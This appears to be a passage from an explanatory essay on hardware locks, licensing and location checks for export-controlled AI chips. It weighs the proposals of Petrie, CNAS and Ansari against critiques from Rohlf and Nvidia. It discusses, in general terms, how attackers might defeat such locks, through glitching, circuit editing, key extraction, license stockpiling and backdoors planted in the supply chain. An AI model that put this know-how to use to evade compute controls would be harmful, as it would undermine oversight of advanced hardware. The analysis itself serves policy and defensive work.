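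Petrie would also mix several kinds of block on one chip, so that a flaw in one kind did not unlock the rest. One kind would use no cryptography. The block and the authority would hold the same 10,000 secret bits, and each challenge would require 50 of them. After 100 licenses, an eavesdropper would have seen at most 5,000 bits, or half. He would then typically know 25 of the next 50 and have to guess the other 25, which takes up to 2<sup>25</sup> tries, or about a year at one per second. That estimate may be too high, because an attacker who could request new challenges might wait for one that required mostly bits he had already seen.

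### A billion dollars for ten thousand chips

The main attacker Petrie considers is a well-funded group outside government, such as a secret project with $1 billion to spend. The design is meant to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips. He gives these figures separately, but together they show how strong the lock has to be. The attacker could spend $100,000 on each of 10,000 chips, or $10,000 on each of 100,000.

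Microsoft wanted an attack on the Xbox One to cost more than about $600. Petrie's opponent could spend more than 160 times as much on each of 10,000 chips.

If every chip has 10,000 blocks and the attacker must disable half of them, a budget of $100,000 per chip comes to $20 a block. That would not pay for an expert to alter a circuit with a focused ion beam, a machine that cuts and deposits material on a chip at microscopic scale. The design should therefore resist an attacker who has to alter the blocks one at a time. A flaw common to all the blocks is more dangerous, because the attacker could spend half the budget finding it and still have $50,000 per chip to exploit it.

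### Digital rights management or the iPhone

Security researcher Chris Rohlf published an early critique of these ideas in April 2024. He considers them very similar to digital rights management, the technology that restricts copying of music, films and games (Rohlf 2024). On this view, the right precedents are the dongles and console locks that owners defeated.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, draws on more encouraging examples. The iPhone's chips keep unauthorized apps from being installed, Google remotely checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers, and many online games use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. CNAS (2024) used the same three examples that December.

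Google's system is the weakest precedent of the three, because Google owns the machines and wants the check to work. The iPhone is a closer match, since some owners have tried hard to install apps that Apple has not approved. It was on fail0verflow's 2010 list of locks broken within 12 months, but Rohlf agrees with CNAS that the Secure Enclave, the iPhone's separate security processor, has largely held up in recent years. Apple could improve its defenses over many models, while an exporter of AI chips might have to rely on its first attempt.

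Rohlf's main objection is that defeating an export control on AI chips is worth far more than unlocking a phone, so he expects an adversary to spend far more on it than anyone has spent on an iPhone jailbreak. He assumes that attackers will find any flaw, and that a state will also try to steal the source code and break into the engineers' computers. The objection is sound, and it also applies to the Xbox One's twelve-year record, since the pirates who wanted free games did not have a government's budget.

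He therefore wants the cost of an attack to rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. A programming mistake that lets anyone run their own code on the lock is a class break, so it fails this requirement. A lock might meet the requirement if attackers needed custom equipment to extract a different key from each chip, which would be a per-unit break.

CNAS says that existing commercial versions of these features are not usually built to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, and estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build adequate protection. Security claims for commercial confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is working on it, also generally exclude sophisticated physical attacks. CNAS recommends offering a public prize for finding flaws in current AI chips and testing the mechanisms in friendly countries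 before anyone depends on them in hostile ones. Wibu's dongle contests lasted only weeks, so a standing prize would be a harder test, although a state that found a flaw would have little reason to claim the money.

The two sides disagree mainly about how good a future lock has to be, and less about today's chips. Rohlf thinks it must be nearly perfect to have lasting value. CNAS would accept a weaker lock at first if inspectors could visit the chips. Rohlf also points out that locking some chips offers no protection if an adversary can get equally capable chips without locks. Rohlf adds that China was reported to be starting 18 semiconductor projects in 2024.

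### What inspectors can add

How strong the lock must be depends on who is attacking it. Ansari expects companies that want to avoid fees or reporting rules to look mostly for mistakes in firmware. A well-funded private group could use glitching and power analysis on selected chips. A state could edit circuits or reverse engineer a whole chip in a specialized laboratory, but Ansari thinks even a state could not plausibly do this to thousands of chips one by one.

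Ansari therefore asks for tamper evidence instead of a lock that nobody can open. An attack on a chip might succeed, but it should leave traces. The proposal is modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material. Console makers could not rely on tamper evidence, because nobody inspected the consoles in customers' homes. AI chips are usually kept together in large data centers, which already have cameras and could admit inspectors.

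Inspectors can examine a random sample instead of every chip. The table shows the chance that a sample from a very large data center includes at least one altered chip.

| Share of chips altered | Sample of 100 | Sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 99% | more than 99.9% |

These figures assume that inspectors recognize every altered chip and that the operator can't steer them away from the altered ones. Under these assumptions, inspectors have the advantage when the attacker needs many chips. Altering 5 percent of a 100,000-chip data center would give the attacker 5,000 unlocked chips, but inspecting a sample of 100 would almost certainly expose him.

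An operator could hide altered chips by reporting them lost, so inspectors would also have to count the missing ones. Petrie and Aarne suggest seals like those used on nuclear material, but note that some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated. They also recall that dozens of Volkswagen employees helped alter the company's cars so they would pass emissions tests they should have failed. The cars behaved differently while regulators were testing them. A chip that only reported its own condition could mislead an inspector in the same way, so somebody has to examine the hardware itself.

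### Ten thousand chips under one roof

Unlocking each chip can also cost less in a data center. Console modders worked on machines that belonged to many people, often in different towns, while a data center's owner may have 10,000 nearly identical chips in one building and can set up a production line for the attack. Staff would improve with practice, and the owner could buy equipment that no console repairman could afford.

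The price of AI chips, however, discourages attacks that could destroy them. A hobbyist who ruined a used console lost little. If an attack destroys one AI chip in ten, the owner spends the price of about 1.11 chips for each one unlocked, before labor and equipment. A failed glitch may only force a restart, but cutting into an enclosure or editing a circuit can destroy the chip. Petrie proposes increasing this risk by placing each lock right beside the transistors that the lock controls.

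Chip makers may also have more control over updates than printer makers do. A printer's owner can disconnect it and keep using old firmware. A chip with an expiring license would soon stop working if its owner did that, and the authority could refuse a new license until the owner installed the latest firmware. CNAS proposes a security module that blocks the chip unless its firmware is up to date. Petrie adds that a maker could require the update as a condition of its warranty, and that the American government could require it of anyone who wanted to buy more chips.

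Rohlf doubts that repairs would be easy, because the adversary has the device. He is right about flaws in the part of the chip that enforces the license or checks the updates. An attacker who controls that part can ignore the license and the updates, as Gaasedelen could after breaking the Xbox One's boot ROM. A flaw elsewhere can be repaired if the owner still needs the next license. No update could change the circuits of Petrie's security blocks, which is one reason he wants several different kinds.

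### Backdoors and stolen keys

Ansari considers sabotage before the chips are sold the more serious threat from a state. An agent at the designer, factory or packaging plant could insert a backdoor into every chip of a production run. Unlocking each chip would then cost almost nothing, however many blocks it had. GCHQ did something comparable when it copied SIM card keys from Gemalto instead of opening the cards.

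Petrie proposes auditing the design, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips to check that they match it. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the guarantee processor's design so that suspicious governments can examine it. They also consider fitting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following the majority, so that a backdoor in one would not be enough to approve a forbidden task.

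The licensing authority's private key would be even more valuable to steal, because whoever had it could issue licenses for every chip that accepted its signatures. Petrie's design builds the matching public key into the circuit, so the maker could not replace it if the private key were stolen. He suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage, and requiring several independent parties to take part in each signature.

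The authority would also have to avoid Sony's PlayStation 3 mistake of reusing a secret number across signatures, because the main security block uses the same signature method, ECDSA. Each signature needs a new secret number, and Petrie allows for 36 trillion licenses over five years, or about 230,000 a second.

### An owner who stops hiding

Tamper evidence deters only an owner who fears discovery. A government that had decided to break an agreement openly could expel the inspectors and take its time attacking the chips. Petrie and Aarne therefore treat verifying a treaty and enforcing it as different tasks. Marks on an enclosure may be enough for verification, but enforcement requires the chip to stop working, either because the enclosure has destroyed something the chip needs or because nobody will renew its license.

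Expiring licenses can stop a chip that no one can reach, because the chip needs regular permission to keep running. Petrie notes that a signal to switch off might never arrive at a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection. The owner of a chip with Petrie's firmware meter could stockpile licenses, so before issuing more, the regulator would want signed proof that the chip had used its earlier ones. The random numbers in the security blocks make stockpiling harder because each license answers one particular challenge.

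The government would then have the chips, its laboratories and no reason to limit the attack's cost or keep it secret. Petrie lists an openly hostile state as his "ambitious" threat model, separate from the billion-dollar project he mainly designs against. Such a state may know of unpublished weaknesses in cryptography, and its engineers may have worked on the chip's design or manufacture. No lock on a car, printer or console is known to have faced an attack of this kind, so these precedents are weak evidence of how long a chip lock would withstand one.

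A lock on an AI chip would not have to last forever. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a chip stops being useful for the most advanced work within three or four years of its successor's launch. If so, a lock that held for that long would protect most of the chip's value for such work. The Xbox One's games had similarly lost value before its lock failed. Older AI chips can still run existing models, though, so a government might consider them worth unlocking much later.

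### Nvidia's case against a kill switch

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its chips had no kill switch and should not have one. He argued that building one in would give hackers and hostile governments a single point to attack and would damage trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper chip as a precedent. The US government promoted that chip in 1993 for encrypting phone calls while keeping access to the keys. Researchers found flaws in it, and the government's plan failed. Reber also rejected comparisons with phones that can be located or erased remotely, saying that owners control those features and can choose not to use them.

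Nvidia has a commercial reason to say this because it sells chips around the world, but customers do care about the issue. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could be tracked or remotely disabled. CSIS expects companies in countries such as France, Germany and Israel to gain customers if buyers associate American chips with built-in enforcement.

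Reber's argument is strongest against a secret switch, which the published proposals do not ask for. CNAS rejects secret monitoring and insecure backdoors, and Petrie and Aarne want a design that outsiders can audit. But even a publicly known lock could be a single point of failure. Petrie acknowledges that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would stop permanently. Flaws in CodeMeter could similarly stop software that a factory had paid for. Petrie recommends backup keys in several places and licenses that last for days, so that a short network failure would not halt a data center.

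Better engineering would not remove the political objection, because a country that buys locked chips gives whoever issues the licenses power over its data centers. Ansari points out that the IAEA, by contrast, can't switch off a nuclear plant. Requiring several governments to approve licenses would spread that power, but nobody has worked out in detail which governments would take part or what would happen if one refused to sign.

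### Finding a chip and disabling it

A chip can report its location without letting anyone shut it down, which demands less of the chip and its owner. Ansari considers a software version possible in the near term. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the response. A response within 10 milliseconds means the chip's key is within about 1,500 kilometers of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

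A smuggler would do better to extract the chip's key and put it in a small device at the approved address than to try a relay attack, which can't make the chip seem closer to the server. A location check therefore also depends on keeping the key secret from the chip's owner. If the check reveals a smuggled chip, the chip keeps working until someone seizes it, unless the maker has also built in a lock that disables chips in the wrong place.

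American proposals differ on whether AI chips should have a way to be disabled. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require export-controlled AI chips to have a way to verify their location, and exporters to report diverted chips. It would not require a switch to disable the chips. Representative Bill Foster of Illinois, a former particle physicist, said that month that he was planning a bill that would also direct regulators to make rules to keep chips from starting up without a proper export license.

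Nvidia has monitoring software that data center operators can choose to install. It can help an operator keep track of its chips, including their location, but it can't disable them. This may be useful to a company that wants to show it still has the chips it bought, but a smuggler can leave the software off.
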